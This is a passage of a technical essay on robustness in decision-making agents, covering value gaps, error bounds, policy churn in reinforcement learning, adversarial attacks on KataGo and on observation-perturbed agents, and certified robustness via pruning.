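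Even strong sensitivity to an added stone is not necessarily a fault. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) describes a way to measure the tension in a position by adding moves and recording how much KataGo's forecast of who will own each point changes. In a close fight, one more stone can decide who owns a large area, so a program that ignored it would play badly.

### Later attacks on Go programs

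In the four years since the Go study, researchers have mostly trained opponents to steer whole games into positions that the program misplays. The best-known weakness is the cyclic one, which a commenter on Panickssery's post used as an example of irrationality. The program builds a ring of stones, misjudges how safe it is, and loses all of it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair this: versions of KataGo trained on cyclic positions, a version put through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a program with a different type of neural network. New opponents beat all of them. KataGo's May 2024 network lost 56% of its games even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. The version that had been through nine rounds, searching 512 positions per move, lost 81% of its games to an opponent trained with less than 5% as much computing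 power. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs that are vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

Losing to such an opponent is not a flip under an irrelevant perturbation, because nobody compares two positions of equal value. But the differences between the attacks come close to being irrelevant perturbations. The rings contain smaller groups of stones in various shapes. According to Tseng and colleagues, the shapes have little effect on the best play, and people find all of them easy to handle. Yet a program that had learned to defend against some shapes still lost to others. The value standard here is the judgement of human players.

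Tseng and colleagues also found the reverse failure, in which a program does not react to a difference that matters. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position, so two identical boards can allow different moves if the earlier positions in their games differed. One opponent exploited this by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a place where the rule stopped KataGo from capturing one back. This opponent won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move.

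KataGo has since gained stronger networks, including two in March and April 2026, so these win rates describe older versions of the program.

### Why an exact maximiser must sometimes flip

Even a perfect maximiser would fail a test that allowed no irrelevant perturbation to cause a flip. Suppose an agent follows a fixed rule that picks action A or action B based on a number, which can take any value between 0 and 1. If the rule picks each action for at least one value, then some arbitrarily small changes in the number will flip the agent's choice.

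If an agent chooses A at one input and B at another, we can find two inputs as close together as we like at which it acts differently. Whatever it chooses at the point halfway between the first two inputs, one of the two halves still has A at one end and B at the other. We keep that half and divide it again. After 20 divisions, the two ends are less than a millionth of the original distance apart.

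The traveller who values Bangkok at 3/4 should switch at p = 3/4, where p is the ticket's chance of yielding Cardiff. At p = 0.7499 she should take Bangkok, and at p = 0.7501 she should take the ticket. This change raises the ticket's value by only 0.0002, which is irrelevant for any reasonable tolerance, but it flips her choice. The flip makes almost no difference to the value she gets, because the value gap, the difference between the best option and the next best, is only 0.0001 on both sides.

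We can't tell whether an agent's rule is good from the point where its choice switches. A traveller who gets every choice backwards switches at the same point as one who gets every choice right, and a traveller who always books Bangkok never switches.

The argument does not apply in two cases. First, the input may come in steps. If the agency sells only tickets with p = 0.7 or p = 0.8, for example, no smaller change is possible. Second, the agent may choose at random near the switch, with the probability of taking the ticket rising smoothly from 0 to 1 as p increases. A small perturbation then changes her choice probabilities only slightly, but she will sometimes take the worse option.

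The argument concerns an idealised rule that always gives an answer. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport considers what happens when a physical mechanism has to apply such a rule. He begins with the old story of a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey starts at x. If the laws of physics are continuous, its position after t seconds depends continuously on x. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there, so for some starting points in between, the donkey has reached neither bale after t seconds, however large t is. Lamport concludes that no mechanism can be guaranteed to turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a fixed time.

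Giving the donkey a special rule for when it can't decide, as people often suggest, doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether the rule applies raises the same problem. Random noise doesn't help either. It stops us from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but a random knock is as likely to keep a badly placed ball from falling as to push it off.

A real agent near its switching point may therefore dither instead of flipping. Lamport points out that this happens where either choice would be acceptable, but dithering can do serious harm. A driver at a railway crossing may have time to cross and also be able to wait safely. If he starts, hesitates and stops on the track, he ends up far worse off than if he had crossed or waited.

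Computer engineers met the same problem in circuits that must decide whether a signal has arrived. Such a circuit can get stuck at a voltage between those that stand for 0 and 1. The chance that it is still stuck falls exponentially with time, so waiting a little longer makes this extremely unlikely. Lamport acknowledges that no experiment can establish perfect continuity or an unlimited delay. In practice, a decision may occasionally take much longer than usual.

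### Small changes in belief that matter

The traveller's flip is harmless, but sometimes a tiny change in an agent's beliefs should move its choice a long way. Suppose a forecaster must name a number a before she learns the true number ω, and her utility is −(ω − a)². An error of 10 gives her a utility of −100. Her best forecast is the probability-weighted average of the possible values of ω.

She starts out certain that ω is 0, so she forecasts 0. Now move a probability of 1/n from 0 to n². The average becomes

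(1 − 1/n) × 0 + (1/n) × n² = n.

No event's probability has changed by more than 1/n. As n grows, this bound approaches 0, but her best forecast moves further from 0.

| n | Probability moved | New possible value of ω | Best forecast | Loss if she still forecasts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

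Even with the best forecast, the forecaster's expected utility falls to −n²(n − 1), so the change makes her much worse off. Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, credits the example to Kadane and Chuang (1978). Stanca also gives a more general version, which allows any starting belief with a finite mean and variance.

If she has good evidence for the new belief, the perturbation is small but highly relevant, and a forecaster who stuck to 0 would make a serious mistake. But suppose her belief changed only because she misread a table, and ω is certain to be 0. The true values of her options are unchanged, so the perturbation is irrelevant, and although she calculates flawlessly, her forecast incurs a loss of n². We therefore have to say whether we are measuring value by the agent's own probabilities, in which case she is a perfect maximiser both times, or by better ones.

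The example depends on ω having no upper limit. If ω must lie between 0 and M, moving a probability of 1/n can shift the average by at most M/n, which goes to zero as n grows. Stanca proves a general result of this kind for payoffs that are bounded and vary continuously with the state of the world. If the set of options is compact, as any finite set is, the best expected utility an agent can get changes continuously with its beliefs. If one option is also uniquely best, the agent's choice converges to that option as the change in belief shrinks.

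The traveller example shows why the second condition matters. The best she can get is 3/4 or p, whichever is larger, and this barely changes as p passes 3/4. But her choice still flips, because the two options are equally good at p = 3/4.

### What the criterion has to specify

A defensible version of Panickssery's criterion needs a set of perturbations, a standard of value and a tolerance. The tolerance has two parts, since we have to say how far the options' values may move before a perturbation becomes relevant, and how large a loss counts as a mistake. With η for the first and δ for the second, the criterion is:

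*An agent is robust in situation x if, after every perturbation in the set that changes the value of each option by at most η, it chooses an option with a loss of at most δ.*

An agent that exactly maximises the chosen standard of value always passes, because its loss is zero even when its choice flips. An agent can no longer pass easily by always booking Bangkok, since the test measures losses rather than flips. For the Go programs, the set of changes was one or two added stones, the standard of value was KataGo with 800 simulations, and the main limits were 0.1 for a change in the chance of winning and 0.5 for a losing move.

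The word "every" makes this a worst-case test, so the result depends heavily on how thoroughly we search for inconsistencies. In randomly chosen pawnless chess positions, Fluri and colleagues found that Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.05% of cases. When they used an algorithm to search for inconsistent positions, the share rose to between 0.2% and 0.5%. To test how an agent behaves in ordinary use, we would instead need to know how often each perturbation occurs, and require a low average loss or a low rate of mistakes.

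An inaccurate measure of value can make equivalent chess positions look different. Hu and colleagues describe earlier tests in which Stockfish, searching ten moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately), gave different ratings to positions that should have been rated the same. The differences disappeared when the search was deep enough. The traveller's preferences can't be checked with a deeper search, so somebody has to decide whether the colour of a brochure can matter to her.

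How often a program fails the test can depend heavily on the tolerance chosen. In a larger random test of Leela with less search, Fluri and colleagues found that ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. These figures measure differences in ratings, and a program can misjudge a position badly without choosing a worse move.

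## When a flipped choice costs something

A chess program's choice depends only on which move it rates highest. If it overrates every move by the same amount, its choice doesn't change. Errors lead it to choose a worse move only if they favour that move over the best one by at least the difference in value between the two.

### The most that a limited error can cost

Suppose our traveller can have Bangkok, worth 0.75 to her, or a ticket worth 0.77, and she may misjudge each by up to 0.02. At worst she rates Bangkok at 0.77 and the ticket at 0.75, so she takes Bangkok and loses 0.02. She would not make this mistake if the ticket were worth 0.80, because she would rate it at least 0.78 and Bangkok at most 0.77.

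In general, let Q(a) be the true value of option a and Q̂(a) the agent's estimate, and suppose no estimate is off by more than ε. If a* is the best option and b is the one the agent chooses, then

Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − ε ≥ Q̂(a*) − ε ≥ Q(a*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the agent misjudges each option by at most ε. The middle step holds because the agent chose b, so b must look at least as good to it as a*. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, so an agent that never misjudges an option by more than ε is a 2ε-maximiser.

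The same inequality limits where flips can occur. If the value gap is larger than 2ε, any wrong choice would lose more than 2ε, which we have just ruled out. The agent therefore chooses the best option both before and after a perturbation, however its errors change within the limit. If the perturbation also shifts each option's true value by up to η, the gap may shrink by up to 2η, so an initial gap above 2ε + 2η is enough to prevent a flip.

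An adversary who controls the errors can raise the loss to its limit of 2ε by making the agent underrate the best option and overrate another. Random errors usually cause a smaller loss.

### Random errors

Suppose there are two options with a value gap of Δ, and the agent's estimate of the difference between them has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. It chooses wrongly when the error outweighs the gap, which happens with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Each wrong choice costs Δ, so the expected loss is

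Δ · Φ(−Δ/s).

| Value gap Δ | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected loss | Chance that two independent attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 46% | 0.046s | 50% |
| 0.5s | 31% | 0.154s | 43% |
| 0.75s | 23% | 0.170s | 35% |
| 1s | 16% | 0.159s | 27% |
| 2s | 2.3% | 0.046s | 4.4% |
| 3s | 0.13% | 0.004s | 0.27% |

As the gap Δ grows, each mistake loses more utility, but mistakes become rarer. The expected loss peaks at about 0.17s, when Δ is near 0.75s. If the traveller's error in reading a ticket's chance p has a standard deviation of s = 0.02, her average loss is largest for tickets worth about 0.015 more or less than Bangkok, at about 0.0034 per offer.

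*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) describes the same three regimes for programs that learn values from noisy experience. When the gap in value between two actions is large compared with the noise, the program rarely mistakes the worse action for the better one. When the gap is tiny, the program may often confuse the two, but either is nearly optimal. Noise causes substantial losses only when the gap is about as large as the noise and neither is small.

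The problem is worse when one choice leads to another. An agent often values a situation by the best option it expects there, but the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose the traveller can stay at home, which she knows is worth 2, or go to a station where every train is worth 0. Her estimate of each train has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. With one train, the train looks better than staying at home only 2.3% of the time. With 100 trains, at least one looks better 90% of the time, and she sets off for the station even though the value gap is still 2. The lemma still holds, because she now overrates the station by about 2.5 on average. Fox and colleagues point out that learning can spread such biases from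 one situation to another, so that an action much worse than the best one comes to look best.

An agent's choices determine what it can learn from. An agent that visits the overrated station may at least learn that its trains are worthless. But *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) argues that even unbiased noise makes choices unstable where the gaps in value between options are small, and that the resulting experience can be less rewarding and less informative, which slows learning.

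### How often near-ties occur

With better estimates, the agent makes fewer mistakes and loses less on average from each one. Suppose the agency's tickets have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an error of 0.02, the traveller chooses wrongly on about 1.6% of offers and loses an average of 0.0002 per offer. If she halves her error to 0.01, she makes half as many mistakes and loses half as much on average from each, so her average loss per offer falls to 0.00005.

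Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, proves a general result of this kind. He wanted to explain why programs often play almost perfectly while their estimates of value are still far from correct. Suppose the probability of meeting a value gap between 0 and t is at most ct^ζ, where c and ζ are constants. Exact ties don't count, since choosing either option costs nothing. By the lemma, an agent with errors of at most ε can choose wrongly only when the gap is at most 2ε, and it then loses at most 2ε. For a single choice, its average loss is therefore at most

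2ε · c(2ε)^ζ = c(2ε)^(1+ζ).

For the evenly spread tickets, ζ is 1, so halving the error quarters the loss. If near-ties are rarer, ζ is larger and the loss falls faster. If we know nothing about how common near-ties are, ζ is 0 and halving the error only halves the bound.

The benefit also depends on how we combine the losses. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, averages their pth powers and takes the pth root, which gives an exponent of 1 + ζ/p. The ordinary average is the case p = 1. As p grows, large losses count for more and the exponent falls towards 1, as in the plain 2ε bound. Kolomeytsev also proves that no better exponent is possible in general.

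A shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order has no value gap, because there is always another quantity almost as good as the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the gap with the rate at which value falls away from the best action, and considers how smoothly the error varies between actions. Suppose the shopkeeper's profit falls by k(a − a*)² when she orders a instead of the best quantity a*, and the error in her profit estimate rises by m with each extra unit. She will order m/(2k) too much and lose m²/(4k), so halving m quarters the loss. If she instead overestimates her profit by the same amount for every quantity, she still orders a* and loses nothing.

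### Errors that add up over time

An agent's losses can accumulate over many choices. Reinforcement learning researchers usually give later payoffs less weight by multiplying a payoff t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a payoff of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that knows the expected payoff of each action and the probabilities of what follows, but has only estimates of how much each state is worth. It chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate payoff and discounted estimated value of the next state. If no estimate is off by more than ε, its total loss is at most

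2γε/(1 − γ).

To see why, consider the state where the agent's total loss is greatest, and call that loss L. The agent's errors are in the value of the next state, so discounting reduces them to at most γε, and by the lemma its choice loses at most 2γε. Its loss from the next state onward is at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.01 = 1.98. Singh and Yee interpret the bound as a loss of about twice the estimation error at every step.

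The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, rules that stay the same, and a discount factor below 1. The error limit must hold in every state, even those the agent rarely visits. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs or probabilities has to estimate the value of each action directly, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 in our example. An agent can lose this much. Suppose it faces the same choice at every step, and one option always pays 0.02 more than the other. If it underrates the better option by 0.01 and overrates the worse one by 0.01, the two look equal, and it may take the worse one forever.

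*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 times the error in estimated values. According to the survey, a 1% error in those estimates therefore causes at most a 198% error in the policy's value. If each payoff lies between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 1% of that range means ε = 1. The bound is then 198, although the agent can lose at most 100. The bound is more useful when ε = 0.01, because it limits the loss to 1.98, about 2% of the range.

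How much of this loss an agent suffers depends on how often it repeats its mistakes. Its total loss equals the expected discounted sum of its losses on each choice, where each loss is calculated as if the agent played perfectly afterwards. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) combines this identity with the 2ε lemma and a limit on how common near-ties are. The relevant frequency is how often near-ties occur along the path the agent actually takes.

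Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending the agent permanently to a bad state. They set the value of the bad state so that eating once and then abstaining is worse, by a small amount g, than always abstaining. An error of g can therefore lead the agent to eat cake every time, which is the worst possible policy.

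With γ = 0.99, the worst policy loses only 1.98g in total, because the agent soon reaches the bad state and has no more choices to get wrong. If eating cake lost the agent g each time without ending the series of choices, the total loss would be 100g.

Bellemare and colleagues use the example to motivate a different way of computing values. An action's value is usually computed on the assumption that the agent will act perfectly afterwards. They instead assume that an agent that returns to the same state will repeat the action. This widens the gap between abstaining and eating from g to 1.98g, so it takes a larger error to make eating look better, and abstaining remains the best choice. Methods that widened the gaps also improved play on Atari video games.

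A small loss can still mean complete failure. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 500 steps away. With γ = 0.99, reaching it is worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066 at the start, so an agent that never gets there loses less than 0.01 and would still count as a 0.01-maximiser.

Computing ε directly requires knowing the optimal values. Singh and Yee instead bound it by recalculating each state's value from the estimates one step ahead. If no value changes by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, changes of at most 0.0001 guarantee that ε is at most 0.01.

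### Policy churn

Programs that learn by trial and error provide a natural test of robustness. Each learning update changes a program's estimates but not the game, so the true values of the actions stay the same. The update is therefore an irrelevant perturbation of the program's internal computation.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often such updates change the preferred actions of programs learning Atari games. One program, DoubleDQN, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each joystick action. After a single update based on 32 remembered moments of play, its preferred action changed in about 10% of states. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change that many, and the median answer was 1,000. DoubleDQN makes about ten million updates during training, so at this rate its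 preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

Late in training on Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the program had stopped improving and its play was arguably optimal, yet each update still changed its preferred action in about 5% of states. The program would fail a stability test that counted flips, but the flips barely lowered its score.

Near-ties are the obvious explanation, and Schaul and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they used a learning method that artificially lowers the values of inferior actions, the value gaps grew and flips became much less frequent. They also studied Catch, a small game where the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. The game is simple enough that its true values can be calculated exactly. Long after the program had learned to play perfectly, its flips occurred mostly in states where the value gap was zero,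 typically with the ball still high up. In states where the choice mattered, flips became less and less common.

The results on redundant actions complicate this explanation. Some joystick actions have the same effect as others. In Pong, only moving up, moving down and staying still matter, but one of the programs could choose from 18 actions. Schaul and colleagues checked which actions replaced which and found no sign that the flips followed these equivalences. When they gave the program three copies of every action, the flips still did not occur mainly between copies.

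So most flips were not swaps between two actions that always do the same thing. They could still have been near-ties, because moving up and moving down may be equally good while the ball is on the far side of the screen. The study can't show how many flips in the Atari games were near-ties, because it measured value gaps with the network's own estimates. If those estimates are wrong, the true gap could be large even where the estimated gap is small. The steady score on Pong makes large true gaps unlikely for most flips in that game, but it is not evidence about games that the program plays badly.

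Schaul and colleagues suspect that flips are so common because learning is noisy and every update to a deep network can affect its estimates in all states. When they froze all but the last layer of the network, flips became much rarer.

A flip can even be useful during learning, because it makes the program try something new. DoubleDQN normally chooses a random action 1% of the time to explore. In many games it learned well without these random actions after the earliest stage of training. But when Schaul and colleagues also made it act on an older copy of its network, which changed only occasionally, its performance collapsed in most games. Still, most of the flips were unnecessary even for exploration, because the effect on exploration was similar when the network that chose the actions was updated 100 to 1,000 times less often.

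Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found that flips can also be harmful. Penalising DoubleDQN's network for changing its estimates in situations outside the current training batch reduced the flips and improved its scores on simplified Atari games. A similar penalty helped programs that control simulated robots. It raised one program's average score on a four-legged walking task from about 3,000 to 4,900 when the program used a network four times the usual width.

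Tang and Berseth argue that unintended changes compound, because a change in estimated values alters the program's choices, and the changed values and choices then distort later updates. If they are right, a flip between two equally good actions may do no immediate harm but still interfere with learning. We therefore can't tell from the improved scores how much harm the individual flips do.

### How small value gaps are in trained networks

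Small value gaps make preferences easy to flip, and gaps are often small in deep reinforcement learning. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements from a DoubleDQN program trained on Seaquest, a submarine game. The program's average action value was 15, but its average value gap was 0.04. With a gap that small, the program could prefer the wrong action if its estimates for two actions were off by just over 0.02 in opposite directions, which is about 0.13% of the average value.

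Gaps this small make sense in a video game, where each choice lasts a fraction of a second and the player can often correct a mistake with the next one. But small losses can add up if the mistakes continue. If the Seaquest program lost 0.04 at every step, with γ = 0.99, its total discounted loss would be 4, more than a quarter of its average action value.

Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a layer to the network that builds each action's value from a shared baseline and a smaller action-specific number, so that training can focus on the differences between actions. They tested the layer on 57 Atari games using DQN, the program on which DoubleDQN is based. In a large majority of the games, the layer increased the relative value gap (the gap divided by the size of the average action value). DQN with the layer also matched the best overall performance of the original DQN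 in less than 40% of the training time.

The larger relative gaps don't necessarily mean the program's choices are more robust, because the new layer also made the estimated values much smaller. Dividing by a smaller number raises the relative gap even if the gap itself stays the same. Robustness depends on how large the gap is compared with the errors that differ between actions. An error in the shared baseline shifts all the values equally, so it cannot cause a flip.

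### What a flip rate can show

If a perturbation leaves the values of the options unchanged and no two options tie for best, an agent that flips its choice has chosen wrongly at least once. An agent whose choices differ in 10% of pairs of attempts must therefore be wrong in at least 5% of attempts. Exact ties, which occurred in most states of Catch, weaken this inference.

A low flip rate doesn't prove that an agent chooses well. If it chooses between two options and is wrong with probability p, two independent attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A flip rate of 4.4% is therefore equally consistent with an agent that is right 97.7% of the time and one that is wrong 97.7% of the time.

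If we can rule out such systematic errors and the noise is roughly normal, we can use the flip rate to work out how large the value gap is compared with the noise. A flip rate of 35%, for example, implies a gap of about 0.75s. But we can't work out the loss without knowing how large s is. Someone choosing between two brands of tea and someone choosing between two medical treatments might both flip 35% of the time, though the second person has far more to lose.

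A higher flip rate does not necessarily mean a higher loss, even when the noise is the same. In the table of random errors, an agent facing a gap of 0.1s gives different answers in half of all pairs of attempts, compared with 4.4% for an agent facing a gap of 2s. Both agents lose an average of 0.046s per choice.

To measure how much worse the flipped choices are, we need a standard of value that doesn't come from the agent's choices, such as the deeper search in the study of meaningless Go stones. For Pong, the final score sets a limit on the total loss from the flips, but we can't tell from it which flips were mistakes.

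## Noise in what an agent perceives and does

The Atari programs flipped because learning kept changing their networks. Errors can also come from a sensor that gives a wrong reading or a motor that makes the wrong movement. Some researchers assume that these errors are random, while others assume that an adversary chooses them. The same agent can look robust to random errors but very fragile when an adversary chooses them.

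### False observations in an unchanged world

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of states that the agent might see when the true state is s. For a car with an imprecise GPS receiver, B(s) might contain every position within three metres of the true one.

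Each step then goes as follows:

1. The world is in state s.
2. An adversary who knows s and the agent's policy π picks a false state ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent sees ŝ and takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state s.

The adversary can only make the driver steer as if the car were somewhere else. It cannot move the car, so the values of the driver's options stay the same and each false observation is an irrelevant perturbation.

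For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful adversary is itself an ordinary decision problem, in which the adversary's actions are false states and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. A computer can solve small cases exactly by repeatedly applying

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average of [R + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and the agent draws its action from π(· | ŝ).

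### A bound on the damage

If a policy acts almost the same way at every state in B(s), the adversary has little influence over the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues use the total variation distance to measure how much the policy differs between states. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a driver turns left with probability 0.7 at her true position and 0.6 at a false one, and otherwise turns right, the distance is 0.1. If she always turns left at one and always right at the other, the distance is 1.

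Let d be the largest such distance between the policy's action probabilities at any state s and at any false state in B(s). According to the theorem, the adversary can reduce the policy's value by at most αd, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

and R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 0.9/0.01) = 182. Total discounted rewards then lie between −10 and 10, so no adversary can cost the agent more than 20. The bound is informative only if 182d is less than 20, which means that d must be below about 0.11.

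The published constant is slightly too small because the proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Suppose an agent on a ledge earns 1 at every time step it stays there. If it steps off, it gets −1 at that time step and every later one. The agent always stays when it sees the ledge, which gives it a value of 10. When it sees the ground, where stepping makes no difference, it steps with probability 0.001. An adversary who shows it the ground instead of the ledge reduces its value to about 9.802. The loss of 0.198 exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.182.

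Restoring the missing factor makes α equal to 2R_max/(1 − γ)², or 200 in this example, and lowers the threshold for d to 0.10. Values span a range of 20, so changing the action probabilities by d at one step lowers the expected value by at most 20d. The adversary can do this at every step, and the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 10, so the total loss is at most 200d, which matches α = 200.

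For an agent that never randomises, d is either 0 or 1. If even one of its choices could flip, the bound is 200, ten times the largest possible loss, even if the flip is between two trains to the same city. The 2ε bound on the loss from misjudged values works much better for such near-ties, because it depends on how far the agent misjudges its options rather than on whether its behaviour changes.

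A policy that ignores what it sees has d = 0, and no adversary can reduce its performance. But the theorem compares a policy only with its own performance without an adversary, which may already be very poor.

### An optimal policy that earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as rooms, and two actions, staying and moving to the next room. Room 3 leads back to room 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving from room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100.

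Without an adversary, the best policy is to move in room 1 and stay in the other two, which earns 100 from any starting point. Suppose an adversary can show the agent any room. It shows room 2 when the agent is in room 1, so the agent stays, and room 1 when the agent is in room 2 or 3, so the agent moves. The agent then always takes the wrong action and earns nothing.

| Policy | Value from room 1 | Value from room 2 | Value from room 3 |
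|---|---|---|---|
| Move in room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The table shows what each policy earns against the worst adversary. The last four policies ignore what the agent sees, so they earn the same with or without interference. Always staying is perfectly robust but useless to an agent that starts in room 1.

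No policy based only on the current observation is best from every room. To earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3, the agent must stay put regardless of what it observes, but then it earns nothing from room 1, where choosing by coin toss would earn 50. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every room. In an ordinary Markov decision process, however, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

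An agent with a memory can do much better if it can observe its rewards. It stays once, and if it gets no reward, it must be in room 1, so it moves on and then stays forever. This strategy earns 99 if the agent starts in room 1 and 100 if it starts in any other room, whatever the adversary shows it. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) makes the general point that an agent may earn more than any memoryless policy by using patterns in its past observations.

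The example also limits what we can say about exact maximisers. To pass a test that measures losses, an agent must pick a good option after every perturbation. But a memoryless agent that sees room 1 can't know whether it is in that room, and no rule for responding to what it sees picks the best action in all three rooms.

### When robustness and optimality agree

The adversary in the example succeeds because the best action differs from room to room. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, consider an adversary that can show the agent only false states with the same best action as the true one. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal against the strongest such adversary, because an agent following it takes the right action whichever of these states it is shown.

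Li and colleagues argue that this restriction excludes very few states in complex tasks. Where values change smoothly, the excluded states are close to ties, so mistakes there lose little value. The argument is weaker where values change abruptly. For example, the edge of a cliff takes up little of the map, but a robot that has to walk along it could fall at any point because of a small error.

Programs trained to approach the optimal policy are often not robust, even if the optimal policy itself usually is. Li and colleagues attribute this to training methods that reduce the average error in estimated values rather than the largest error. Suppose a robot's position is a number between 0 and 1 and action A is always best. The robot's estimates favour A except in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide, where they favour B. The robot is wrong at only 0.01% of positions, but every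 position is within 0.005 of one of these intervals, so an adversary who can shift the robot's position reading by that much can always make it choose B. Li and colleagues prove that in some decision problems a program can have an arbitrarily small average error and still be vulnerable at almost every state. If the largest error is small enough, only states near a point where the best action changes are vulnerable.

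Zhang and colleagues found that a standard program for playing the Atari game Pong scored 21, the maximum, under normal conditions but −21, the minimum, when an attacker changed the brightness of each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. They then trained a program with a penalty for changing its preferred action when the state it observed differed slightly from the true one. This program scored 21 with and without the attack. A similar penalty raised a simulated humanoid robot's average score even when nobody was attacking it, from about 5,270 to 6,620. Under the strongest attack, the robot's score rose from 884 to 6,074.

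Robustness can also be expensive. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary the researchers could find. These are the average scores for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner:

| Training | No noise | Random noise | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
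| Ordinary | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Against the adversary | 1,412 | 1,363 | 1,079 |

Adversarial training made the runner far more robust but reduced its ordinary score by 72%. The researchers attribute this loss to the difficulty of finding a good policy rather than to a conflict between robustness and ordinary performance. When the adversary is strong, there are many mediocre policies that no small adjustment improves, and training gets stuck at one of them. Weakening the adversary during training reduced the problem.

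### Guarantees and their price

Testing an agent against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, instead calculate guarantees from the sizes of a network's weights. Their bound on the damage is

α · c · L · ε,

where ε is the largest allowed error in the observation, L limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, and c converts changes in output into changes in action probabilities. They take α from Zhang and colleagues, so their guarantees need the same small correction.

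Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. Pedley and colleagues compute L from the absolute values of the weights, so pruning can never increase L or loosen the guarantee.

The paper's title goes further than this result, because a tighter guarantee doesn't always mean a more robust agent. Suppose a network passes its input x along two paths and subtracts one from the other, so that its output is x − x = 0. The output never changes, but L is 2 because the calculation ignores the cancellation. Pruning the second path reduces L to 1 but makes the output x, so any error in the input now changes the output.

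Pruning can also make the agent worse at its task. Pedley and colleagues split their bound on an agent's shortfall under attack into three parts: the original network's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost by pruning, and the damage an adversary can still do to the pruned network. As they prune more weights, their bound on the adversary's damage falls, but the performance lost by pruning can grow. Pruning every weight would leave a policy that ignores its input, which would have a perfect robustness guarantee but probably perform very badly. With moderate pruning on three simulated robots, they improved certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the original performance.

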